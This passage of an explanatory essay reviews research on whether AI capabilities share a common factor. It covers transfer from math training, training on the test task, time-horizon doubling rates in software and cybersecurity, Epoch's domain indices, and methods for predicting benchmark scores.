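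For *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on mathematics alone. Its score on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, rose from 13% to 56%. Scores also rose on all eight benchmarks outside mathematics, by 15 points on the science questions of GPQA Diamond and 11 on the coding test LiveCodeBench, but by only 3 on medical exam questions and 1 on following instructions. The largest gain, from 11% to 65% on the planning test ACPBench, is doubtful because a later team measured the original model at 54%. Most of that gain probably reflects how Huan and colleagues prompted or graded the original model.

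That later team was Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained the same Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems from Huan's collection and did the same with Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. They then tested both on 18 benchmarks, 14 of them outside mathematics. A selection of the scores, in percent:

| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
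|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |

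After training on the same problems, Qwen gained 12 points on average across the four mathematics benchmarks, and Gemma gained only 2. Outside mathematics, eight of Qwen's 14 scores rose and six fell, with a median change of about 2 points. Ten of Gemma's 14 fell. The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight of these 14 benchmarks.

CoQA grades answers by their word overlap with a reference answer, so the large gains on it may not reflect better understanding. A model could gain many points just by learning to answer more briefly.

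If one underlying ability drove all the scores (the deep world), a 12-point gain in mathematics should have brought substantial gains almost everywhere. If developers improved each ability separately (the purely contingent world), the other scores should have stayed about the same, apart from noise. Qwen's results fit neither, because several scores rose by 5 points or more while others fell by 7 or 8. The smaller changes also seem to depend on details of the training run. Instruction following improved slightly in Huan's experiment but got 7 points worse in Cheng's, although both started from the same model.

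Cheng and colleagues also added 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training. With these problems, Qwen scored 30% on the coding test CodeContests, compared with 24% when trained on mathematics alone. Its score on the mathematics test AIME 2024 was also higher, at 46% compared with 33%. Practice at coding may therefore help with mathematics, although this compares just two training runs. Tool use and instruction following declined slightly further.

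Their explanation is that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model chooses each of its existing strategies. Suppose that on a new kind of problem a model uses strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and that earlier mathematics training favoured A and B. In the limiting case of their theory, C disappears and the other two keep their proportions, so A's share rises from 50% to 0.5 / 0.8, or about 63%. The model gets better at problems that need A and fails at problems that need C, but its general ability does not improve.

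Cheng and colleagues checked this on 240 questions, with 16 answers per question from Qwen both before and after training. A language model sorted the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7, and only 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the 16 answers from before training. Some of those strategies may have been rare before training rather than new. The results support the idea that training narrows the choice of strategies, but they don't show that the narrowing caused the gains and losses on other benchmarks.

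Other experiments also give mixed results. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that mathematics training helped on other mathematics tests but did not readily transfer to other domains, and that the largest models got worse at a logic puzzle. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that mathematics training maintained or slightly improved general reasoning and coding scores in two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters. The paper takes this as evidence that reasoning patterns transfer, but steady scores are what one would expect if the abilities were separate.

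The method of training matters as much as the subject. When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen to imitate worked solutions instead, its AIME 2024 score rose to 63%, but LiveCodeBench fell from 29% to 19% and IFEval from 66% to 22%. Two other scores fell to zero, probably because the model stopped giving answers in the required form rather than because it lost all its knowledge. Huan and colleagues found similar losses from imitation, and in their survey of more than 20 open models, most of those that did well in mathematics did not transfer their gains to other domains.

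These results are hard to reconcile with a strict version of the deep world, in which developers can only improve all abilities together. But the controlled experiments cover fairly small models and only the last stage of training. Most of a model's general ability may come from pre-training, the much longer first stage in which it learns to predict text, and these experiments don't test whether gains at that stage are equally uneven.

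### Training on the test task

A model can also beat another on a benchmark because its training prepared it better for that kind of test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this "training on the test task". For example, developers might add exam-style questions to the pre-training data or choose the mix of texts that gives the best benchmark scores. This doesn't involve leaked test questions, and the paper treats it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

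They compared 56 base models (models without later training as assistants) on MMLU and GSM8K, using the equation

score = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

*C* is training compute, *c* is the point at which models start to beat chance, and *r* is the score from guessing. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal compute. This advantage was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

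The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on both tests. To check the explanation, they gave this kind of training to some older models but not others, which produced gaps of 9 and 22 points. Giving both groups the extra training removed those gaps too.

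Memorised questions probably don't explain newer models' advantage. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no clear lead in the original format, where a model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability as a continuation. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the same questions as multiple choice, newer models did better than older ones. They had become better at the multiple-choice format, a skill that would raise scores on many benchmarks at once and make those scores correlate.

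Apparent general progress came largely from preparation that developers chose to do, which seems to support the contingent world. But preparation can also hide a common factor if each developer prepares its models for different tests. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) gave 61 models equal preparation for 24 benchmarks by training a separate copy of each model for each benchmark. The average rank correlation between benchmarks (Kendall's τ) rose from 0.52 to 0.76, with increases for 274 of the 276 pairs. The first component's share rose from 70% to 86%, and from 74% to 93% among Qwen models alone.

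Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that the extra training itself did not make the models more alike. Among base models, how well a model predicted ordinary text before the extra training correlated at 0.78 with its benchmark results afterwards. The common factor therefore seems to exist before anyone prepares the models for a test.

The first component may still not be a single ability. The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and the component rises with pre-training compute, which could improve many separate skills at once. The experiment also required training a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, 1,464 copies in total. Larger models seem to learn almost any of these tasks better than smaller ones, but they still need training on each task. If that holds for frontier models, compute determines how good a model could become at most tasks, and developers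 decide which tasks it reaches that level on.

Ilić and Gignac think their general factor may reflect achievement, meaning trained expertise, rather than intelligence, which they tie to solving novel problems. A large factor on tests that developers have prepared for could reflect either.

### What spending on training environments shows

Developers now invest heavily in specialised data, including reinforcement learning environments for particular industries, where a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for doing them well. Burnham considers this stronger evidence for the contingent world than the Claude pattern. If progress in coding also made models better at accounting, developers would have little reason to pay for accounting tasks.

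He also notes that developers might be spending this money even though reinforcement learning transfers very well. Suppose an accounting environment raises accounting by 10 points and every other office skill by 6. Despite this strong transfer, a company with accounting customers would still buy the environment, because a 10-point gain in accounting is worth more to it than the 6 points it would get from a legal environment. Developers might also buy many different environments because they expect variety to produce general skill. The spending is therefore evidence against the strict deep world, but we can infer little from it about how much transfer there is.

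Spending on each additional industry would be better evidence of whether abilities transfer than total spending, which also rises when developers simply try to cover more industries. If transfer is strong, a model trained on twenty industries should start the twenty-first at a higher level and need less practice to reach a given score. If the abilities are separate, the twenty-first should cost about as much as the first.

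In the contingent world, where developers improve many separate abilities at once, Burnham expects capabilities to keep improving broadly, but only while growth and investment let developers pay for every gain. If funding tightens, a forecaster should expect progress to slow first on the skills that customers value least.

Burnham suggests testing for a common ability with a benchmark that measures something unusual and whose questions haven't leaked. If scores on it still followed general capability, that would be evidence for the deep world. But outsiders don't know what models saw in training, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual. He also suspects that benchmarks get more attention when top models do badly on them. If so, the unusual benchmarks people hear about would make abilities look more separate than they are.

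## Do different skills improve at the same speed?

Two skills can correlate perfectly and still improve at different speeds, as A and B did in the toy case. Comparing their speeds requires a unit that means the same thing for both. Percentage points don't work because benchmarks saturate. ECI points don't work either, though showing why takes a little algebra. The best candidate so far is the time a skilled human takes to do a task, which is the unit of METR's time horizon.

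METR studied time horizons in several domains in 2025 and found exponential trends similar to the one for software, although the horizons themselves were at different levels, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

If the trends are parallel, a weak domain follows a strong one with a fixed delay. Suppose the horizon is 60 minutes in one domain and 1 minute in another, and both horizons double every four months. The weaker domain needs about 5.9 doublings to reach 60 minutes, so it is about two years behind. But if its horizon doubles only every six months, it needs about three years, and by then the gap between the two domains has grown from 60-fold to more than 450-fold. A forecaster therefore needs to know how similar the trends are.

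### From success rates to a doubling time

METR has each model attempt each task six times and then fits a curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, α is the model's ability, and β is how much each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the log-odds are zero, so its base-2 logarithm is α/β. At 80% success the log-odds are 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 1.39/β doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% ones. A factor of five is 2.3 doublings, so β must be about 0.6.

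If β is the same for all models, the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons stays constant, so both double at the same pace. METR finds very similar trends at the two thresholds. A doubling time measured at 80% in one domain is therefore comparable to one measured at 50% in another, but the horizons themselves are not.

The formula also shows that a doubling time depends on more than the rate of improvement. It equals β divided by the monthly increase in α. If α rises by 0.15 a month, which multiplies the odds of success on any given task by about 1.16, a β of 0.6 gives a doubling time of four months. In a domain where longer tasks mostly repeat the same easy steps, β might be 0.3. If the odds of success on any given task improved at the same rate there, the horizon would double every two months.

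Even within METR's own tasks, equal proportional increases in time horizon aren't equally difficult to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted data on 228 tasks and 26 models, using a curve instead of a straight line to relate a task's difficulty to the time it takes humans. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range were about equally hard for the models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If other domains also have flat stretches, a domain can seem to improve quickly simply because its models are crossing one.

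### Doubling times for software and cybersecurity

METR's original paper estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the analysis with a revised set of 228 tasks, up from 170, and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the period since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for the period since 2024. The trend became steeper because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR also changed its evaluation software and estimated horizons for fewer models, but it attributes most of the change in horizons to the new tasks and random noise.

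For cybersecurity, the main estimates come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Its tasks require models to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months at both 50% and 80% success, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In February 2026, it estimated 4.7 months at 80%, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, performed well above both trends.

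Two further estimates cover cybersecurity. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's method to five benchmarks and found a doubling time of about 5 months. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, measured human task times by testing ten security professionals. It found doubling times of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

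The last column of the table converts each doubling time to growth over one year.

| Estimate | Tasks | Success rate | Period | Doubling time (months) | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, old task set | Software | 50% | Since 2023 | 5.4 | 4.6× |
| METR, new task set | Software | 50% | Since 2023 | 4.3 | 6.9× |
| METR, new task set | Software | 50% | Since 2024 | 2.9 | 17× |
| AISI, from METR's data | Software | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.2 | 7.2× |
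| Peters | Cyber | 50% | Up to June 2025 | about 5 | 5.3× |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber | 50% | Since 2019 | 9.8 | 2.3× |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber | 50% | Since 2024 | 5.7 | 4.3× |
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 50% and 80% | Not stated | 8 | 2.8× |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.7 | 5.9× |

AISI considers its 4.7 months close to the 4.2 months it gets from METR's software data. The difference is too small to be meaningful. Leaving out any single model moves AISI's figure to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's interval for the trend since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, or about 3.5 to 5.3 months. But the figures are also too uncertain to show that the two speeds are equal. The estimates for software alone range from 2.9 to 5.4 months, even though they all use METR's tasks.

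Some of that range comes from the choice of period. Lyptus's doubling time is nearly twice as long when the data series starts in 2019. If progress has sped up, every estimate depends on its starting date, and two domains can be compared only over the same years. The drop in AISI's doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 may reflect a different starting date or a few strong new models, as well as faster progress.

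Software and cybersecurity also overlap. METR's "software" tasks include machine learning and cybersecurity, and AISI describes software engineering as a related but broader set of skills. If the two are largely the same skill, their doubling times should be similar, so the similarity is little help in forecasting progress in law or bookkeeping.

### Why horizons from different studies can't be joined up

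Peters found a 50% horizon of 6 minutes for the best models in June 2025. Lyptus found about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which METR was measuring by February 2026. Going from the first figure to the second would be a 30-fold increase in eight months, or a doubling every 1.6 months. Neither study found a rate close to that in its own data. Peters used single-shot evaluations, while Lyptus allowed two million tokens per task, and the two studies also used different benchmarks and human times.

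AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that results stay comparable over time. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit holds back recent models most, since they make better use of extra tokens, so it probably makes the trend look slower than it would without the limit.

Human times are another source of error. AISI timed experts on a little over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. METR measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, carried the uncertainty in METR's human times through to the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

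Doubling times are more reliable because an error that multiplies every human time by the same amount shifts the trend line without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length still distorts them. Suppose each doubling in the recorded human times is really 1.2 doublings, because the people who attempted the hardest tasks were also the most skilled. A measured doubling time of six months would then actually be five. ErnestScribbler says this is the only bias that METR's published data can't rule out. The bias would matter even more when comparing domains, since there is no reason for recruits in cybersecurity and software to be selected in the same way.

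Task length also leaves out much of what makes a task hard. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. A task set with more of the tasks it always completes would give it a longer horizon, even if the tasks took people just as long.

### Domains that lag or resist measurement

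Operating a computer through its screen was an early example of a skill that lagged. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* gives scores on the computer-use test OSWorld from early 2025, when the best models could do roughly hour-long tasks on METR's measure. People scored about 73%, with a median time of 112 seconds per task, while the best systems scored a little over 40%. The 50% horizon for those tasks would therefore have been under about two minutes, at least 30 times shorter than for software. With a four-month doubling time, that would put computer use about 20 months behind. But one set of old scores can't show whether the gap was closing or what current models can do.

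Newer evidence covers tasks that require judgment. METR updated its tasks in November 2026, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Models did much worse on two of the more open-ended tasks. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

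The article's explanation is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, and is harder to apply when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. If this is right, judgment should improve more slowly. However, the two results measure only how good models are now. A domain can be far behind and still be improving just as fast, so comparing rates of improvement would require several models' scores on the same tasks.

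Automatic checking also affects which doubling times researchers have measured. METR's standard tasks need success criteria that a program can apply, so the domains with well-measured trends tend to be the ones where reinforcement learning works well. Similar speeds among these domains are weak evidence about the domains that nobody can score automatically. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that most evidence on reasoning techniques comes from a few domains, and that further tests, for instance on legal and scientific reasoning, are needed to show how far the gains extend.

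The speed of progress on real research work is contested. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data on tasks inside the company to argue that the horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend imply. Four months is a short time for such a comparison. At a doubling time of 4.2 months, the horizon should grow by a factor of only 1.9, and a change in the mix of tasks that employees give the models could hide much of that growth. OpenAI's data come from actual work, which METR's standard tasks only approximate, but it would take a longer record to establish a different rate.

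### Why the ECI can't compare speeds

The ECI covers many more benchmarks than any time-horizon study, so one might hope to read the speed of each domain from it. The formula rules this out. Suppose mathematical skill is always κ times general capability *C*. A mathematics benchmark with slope *a* and difficulty *d*, both measured on the scale of mathematical skill, then has an expected score of

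σ(a(κC − d)) = σ(aκ(C − d/κ))

The right-hand side is an ordinary ECI curve with slope *a*κ and difficulty *d*/κ. The fit therefore matches the scores perfectly without a separate speed for mathematics, by giving the benchmark a steeper slope and a different difficulty.

In this example, κ = 2, so mathematics improves twice as fast as general capability. The benchmark has *a* = 1 and *d* = 4, and general capability rises by one unit a year (in arbitrary units, not ECI points).

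| Year | General capability | Mathematical skill | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 12% |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 88% |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 98% |

Suppose instead that mathematics improves at the same speed as everything else, and that the benchmark has a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 2. In year 3, the expected score is σ(2 × (3 − 2)), or 88% again, and the other years match as well. The same scores can therefore come from a fast-improving skill on an ordinary test, or from a skill improving at the usual speed on a test whose problems are all about equally hard. We can't tell which from scores alone, no matter how many models we test.

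Steeper slopes for mathematics benchmarks as a group would be suggestive evidence at best that mathematical skill improves faster. In the earlier example, GSM8K had a slope of 0.15 and OTIS Mock AIME had a slope of 0.25. If both measure the same mathematical skill, κ is the same for both, so the difference must come from the tests. Differences between tests can therefore affect slopes as much as the differences in speed we want to detect.

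Fitting a separate index to each domain doesn't help either, because each index would have an arbitrary unit, and five points in mathematics couldn't be compared with five points in software. Time horizons avoid this problem because they are measured in people's working time, which doesn't depend on the models' scores, although the link between time and difficulty may still differ between domains.

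If mathematical skill is any straight-line function of general capability, the fitted slope and difficulty account for it, but they can't account for a change in that relationship. If mathematics keeps pace with general capability for two years and then jumps ahead, no single slope and difficulty will match the scores before and after, and the newer models will score higher in mathematics than the index predicts.

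### Epoch's domain-specific indices

Epoch AI's indices for software engineering and mathematics use subsets of the benchmarks in the general index. As *Domain-specific ECI* explains, Epoch keeps each benchmark's slope and difficulty fixed at their values from the general fit. It then re-estimates each model's capability from its scores in that domain alone, using the older least-squares method.

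In the example with κ = 2, the general fit gives the mathematics benchmark a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 2. A model with a general capability of 3 scores 88%, which has log-odds of 2, so its mathematics index is 2 + 2/2 = 3, the same as its general capability. A year later, the index and general capability are both 4. Mathematical skill has risen by two units but the index has risen by one, because the fixed slope already accounts for mathematics improving twice as fast as general capability.

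The mathematics index does show when a model's mathematical skill is unusual for its general capability. If another model with a general capability of 3 has a mathematical skill of 8 instead of 6, it scores 98%, and its mathematics index is 4. Epoch interprets its own figures the same way. A model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160. Epoch's findings about Claude's strength in software rest on the same kind of comparison.

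Epoch says these indices can't be used to assess long-term trends in different domains, because the method makes them all rise at the same overall pace as the general index. The software and mathematics indices form nearly parallel lines when plotted together, and they would do so even if mathematics had been improving twice as fast as software since 2023. Epoch says the indices can detect a one-off jump in capability, or a family of models that goes from underperforming to overperforming in a domain.

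For each domain value, Epoch takes about 1,000 plausible sets of benchmark parameters and redraws the model's scores in that domain ten times for each set. The spread of the resulting 10,000 or so estimates gives the 90% interval. If a model has scores on only two benchmarks in the domain, redrawing them gives little information about how it would do on a third.

### The Cyber ECI and the jump in exploit development

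Epoch could not build a cybersecurity index in the same way, because the general pool contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. It added 34 of them, refitted all the benchmarks together by least squares, and estimated each model's capability from its cyber scores. As a result, some models have a Cyber ECI but no general ECI. Forecasters using the general index would have had practically no data on cybersecurity just before it changed sharply.

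The first version appeared in June 2026 with about fifteen benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that the version of Claude Mythos Preview released to selected companies in April is about 7 months ahead of the linear trend in cyber capability since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and that GPT-5.5 is about 3 months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months). This is a proper use of a domain index because it compares cyber capability with its own earlier trend, not with the trend in another domain.

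AISI also found both models above trend, but the two findings aren't independent. Epoch's index includes AISI's cyber challenges and its simulated network attacks, and Epoch names the latter as one of the main sources of the jump. Some of the other inputs are rough. Epoch read several scores off published charts, and it estimated that only about 65% of the vulnerabilities in one benchmark, ExploitGym, could be exploited as the test requires. (It says any figure of 50% or more gives similar results.)

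Even within cybersecurity, different skills may have improved at different speeds. Most of the benchmarks measure exploit development, turning a known weakness into a working attack. No unsaturated benchmark measured how well models find weaknesses in source code. Companies with access to Mythos Preview reported finding far more of them, and in May, reported serious vulnerabilities across 21 organisations were 262% above their 2025 level. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same bugs with the same funding. On curl, a heavily checked piece of networking software, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch concludes that there was a clear leap in exploit development, but that it is unclear how much discovery advanced.

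### What carries over from one domain to another

Time horizons have grown exponentially in the domains that METR compared, and the cyber studies found the same, so a forecaster can assume with some confidence that horizons are growing in a new domain too. But the length of the horizon in one domain is not a reliable guide to its length in another, given gaps like the one between software and computer use, so a forecast for a new domain has to start from at least one measurement made there.

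Forecasters can reasonably apply one domain's rate of improvement to a closely related domain if a program can check the results in both and they allow a wide margin of error. AISI put Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% cyber horizon at 16 minutes. At the software doubling time of 4.2 months, that horizon would reach 14 hours in two years. AISI's February estimate of the cyber doubling time gives about 9 hours, and its November estimate gives about 2. The choice between the two cyber estimates therefore changes the forecast more than replacing the February estimate with the software rate does.

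All three forecasts would have been too slow. Within a year of Sonnet 4.5's release, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more. Six tasks are too few to determine how long its horizon is, and AISI doesn't know whether the leap is the start of a faster trend. But a forecast based on the software rate would have been closer than one based on the November trend for cyber.

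There is no measured rate of improvement for judgment-heavy work, so a rate borrowed from software can't be checked, and the software trend doesn't cover physical work at all. Developers keep spending more on training and on new kinds of tasks, which supports a guess that models will improve at such work but not an estimate of how fast. Applying a four-month doubling time to it would assume that progress is just as fast without automatic checking, and the results from METR's open-ended tasks give some reason to doubt that.

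## How well does one measure predict results it was not built on?

A correlation summarises scores that researchers already have. Prediction is a harder test because they have to settle on a formula before they check it against scores they held back. If they hold back scores at random, the remaining data still include models a little stronger and a little weaker than the ones they want to predict. Holding back every model released after a certain date makes the test harder, because they have to extrapolate, as forecasters of AI progress always do. Any change in how two skills relate will then make the prediction less accurate.

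### Observational scaling laws

Scaling laws relate a model's performance to the computing power spent on training it. To fit one, a developer usually trains several sizes of model in the same way. That is expensive, so most such laws rest on three to five models from one family. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, instead used models that others had already trained. Some families get more ability out of the same compute than others, so compute is a poor common scale for them. Ruan and colleagues replaced it with the principal components of ordinary benchmark scores:

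S = θ_f × log C + ν_f

log-odds of the score on a harder test = β · S + α

*S* is a model's list of component scores, *C* is its training compute, and *f* is its family. Each family has its own θ and ν, but β and α are the same for every model, so one curve for the harder test can be fitted to models from all the families.

The data covered 77 models from 21 families and eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three explained about 97%. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9). These results gave both equations some support before anyone used them for prediction.

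The first equation can also be used to compare model families. Suppose capability rises by 1 for every tenfold increase in compute in two families, but one family scores 0.5 higher at the same compute. A model from that family then matches a model from the other family that used about 3.2 times as much compute (10 to the power 0.5). Ruan and colleagues express every model's capability as the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it. They can do this even for GPT-4, whose training compute is secret.

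For the main test, they fitted the curves to the 47 models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. The targets included four tasks that other researchers had called "emergent", meaning that scores stay near chance for small models and then seem to jump for larger ones. Predictions from the components were much more accurate than predictions from compute or model size. On the two arithmetic tasks, too many of the smaller models already had near-perfect scores, so the researchers lowered the compute limit to a quarter of its original value. They also dropped GSM8K from the inputs, because it tests school arithmetic and so overlaps heavily with the tasks being predicted.

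They also published their fitted curves in May 2024, before the next models came out. By September they had scores for 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the predictions were still accurate. This is stronger evidence than the original test, because no one could have adjusted the curves to fit models that had not been released. But four months is a short time, and most of the new models were trained in the same kind of way as the old ones.

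There is much less evidence for agent tasks, in which a model takes actions over many steps. Ruan and colleagues held out only the top 10% of models, so they tested their predictions on GPT-4 and Claude 2 for one benchmark and on GPT-4 alone for the other. The predictions were accurate even though the held-out models scored more than 10 points above the rest, but a curve can pass close to one or two results by chance.

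The second equation also needs the new model's scores on the standard benchmarks, so it can't forecast a model that no one has tested. A forecaster would first have to guess the component scores, for example from planned compute, which predicts them only within a model family. Frontier models have since saturated several of the eight benchmarks, so the same components would be of little use for today's strongest models.

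### Do factors predict better than model size?

Kearns expected factors to predict new benchmarks better than principal components, because principal components also capture variation specific to individual tests. His "structured capabilities model" therefore uses factor analysis, and it also lets model size influence the factors directly.

To compare the methods, he left out each of his 19 reasoning subtasks in turn and estimated the models' abilities from the other 18. He then fitted the relationship between those abilities and scores on the missing subtask, using the lowest 80% of the scores, and predicted the top 20%. The errors below are average squared errors on a transformed score scale. The last column excludes the "temporal sequences" subtask, on which all three methods did worst.

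| Method | All 19 subtasks | Without temporal sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Model size alone | 3.56 | 2.35 |
| Principal components | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Structured capabilities | 1.16 | 0.89 |

The evidence for Kearns's claim that his model is the better predictor is weak. The model won on 12 of the 19 subtasks, and a test of the difference in average error gave p = 0.637. A sign test, which counts only the wins, gives p = 0.36. About 70% of the gap between the two average errors comes from one subtask, temporal sequences.

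The comparison with size is much clearer, because both methods predict every subtask better than size does. Scores on other tasks therefore contain useful information that parameter count lacks. This is further evidence that the general factor is not just a proxy for size, although the extra information could reflect training compute or data quality rather than a single ability.

The large errors on temporal sequences also show the risk of extrapolating from weaker models. Kearns found that this subtask depends mostly on a factor that appears only in the largest models. If the weaker models all do about equally badly, their scores reveal little about how steeply scores will rise in stronger models. Ruan and colleagues successfully predicted several such rises, but Kearns's results suggest that this won't always work.

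### Filling in missing scores

Other researchers have tried to predict whatever scores happen to be missing. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with 23% of the possible combinations available. Their method, BenchPress, first puts percentage scores on a log-odds scale and standardises each benchmark. It then predicts each missing score as

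average score + how strong the model is + how easy the benchmark is + a correction

The correction uses two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark. Each model number is multiplied by the matching benchmark number, and the two products are added. This can account for a model that scores higher on coding benchmarks, for example, than its overall strength suggests. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two numbers because using more made predictions of hidden scores worse. The available scores are too few and too noisy for a third number to help, so the choice of two doesn't mean that models have only two abilities.

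When half of each model's scores were hidden at random, the predictions of those scores had a median error of 4.6 points. The table completed with these predictions also ranked most pairs of models correctly. It had the right order for 92% of pairs at least five points apart on a benchmark, and for 84% of all pairs that weren't tied.

This test resembles filling gaps in a table more than forecasting. A harder test covered 27 models and used only data from models released before each one. The reported median error in predicting a new model's remaining scores was 9.20 points when one score was revealed, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

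The improvement is smaller than it appears from these figures, because each revealed score counts as a prediction with zero error. Suppose a model has 30 scores, close to the average of 31 in the table. With ten revealed, a third of its errors are zero, so the median over all 30 is close to the lower quartile of the 20 real errors. If the real errors are roughly normal, the medians for hidden scores alone would be about 9, 6 and 5 points with one, five and ten scores revealed. Going from one revealed score to five still helps a lot, but going from five to ten helps much less than it appears to.

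Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that five benchmarks (GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1) can recover the rest of a model's public scores to within 3.93 points. They also chose those five by searching for the best result on the same table, and they warn against reading the figure as an estimate for new data.

Their study of when predictions fail is more useful to a forecaster. Errors were larger for weaker models, models with few known scores, and benchmarks with widely varying scores. Removing the benchmarks most strongly correlated with the target also made predictions worse, but removing all benchmarks in the same subject category had no clear effect. For instance, a mathematics score seems about as predictable without other mathematics tests as with them. This fits the strong correlations between subjects, although the test covered only 43 benchmarks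 and could have missed a small effect.

Predictions were also less accurate when they were based on older models. The researchers predicted the scores of the newest third of the models from three known scores each, and their predictions were significantly better when they trained on the middle third than on the oldest third. The relationships between benchmarks therefore change over time, and one fitted today will probably predict next year's models less well than this year's.

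Zeng and Papailiopoulos also asked GPT-5.5 to predict the same hidden scores from the results of five similar models. Its median error was 4.70 points, about the same as BenchPress's, when it wasn't given the names of the models and benchmarks, and 3.50 points when it was. The names may have helped because GPT-5.5 had learned something useful about each model's strengths, or because it had memorised published scores, so only the result without names is a fair measure of prediction.

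### What individual answers add

A benchmark score reduces hundreds of answers to one number. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, use the answers themselves to predict a model's missing score. Their method converts each question and answer into a list of numbers that represents its content, then measures how similar two models' answers are, giving more weight to pairs of answers whose questions are similar. The two models don't need to have answered any of the same questions. The method uses these similarities to place each model on a map, then predicts a missing score from the scores of nearby models.

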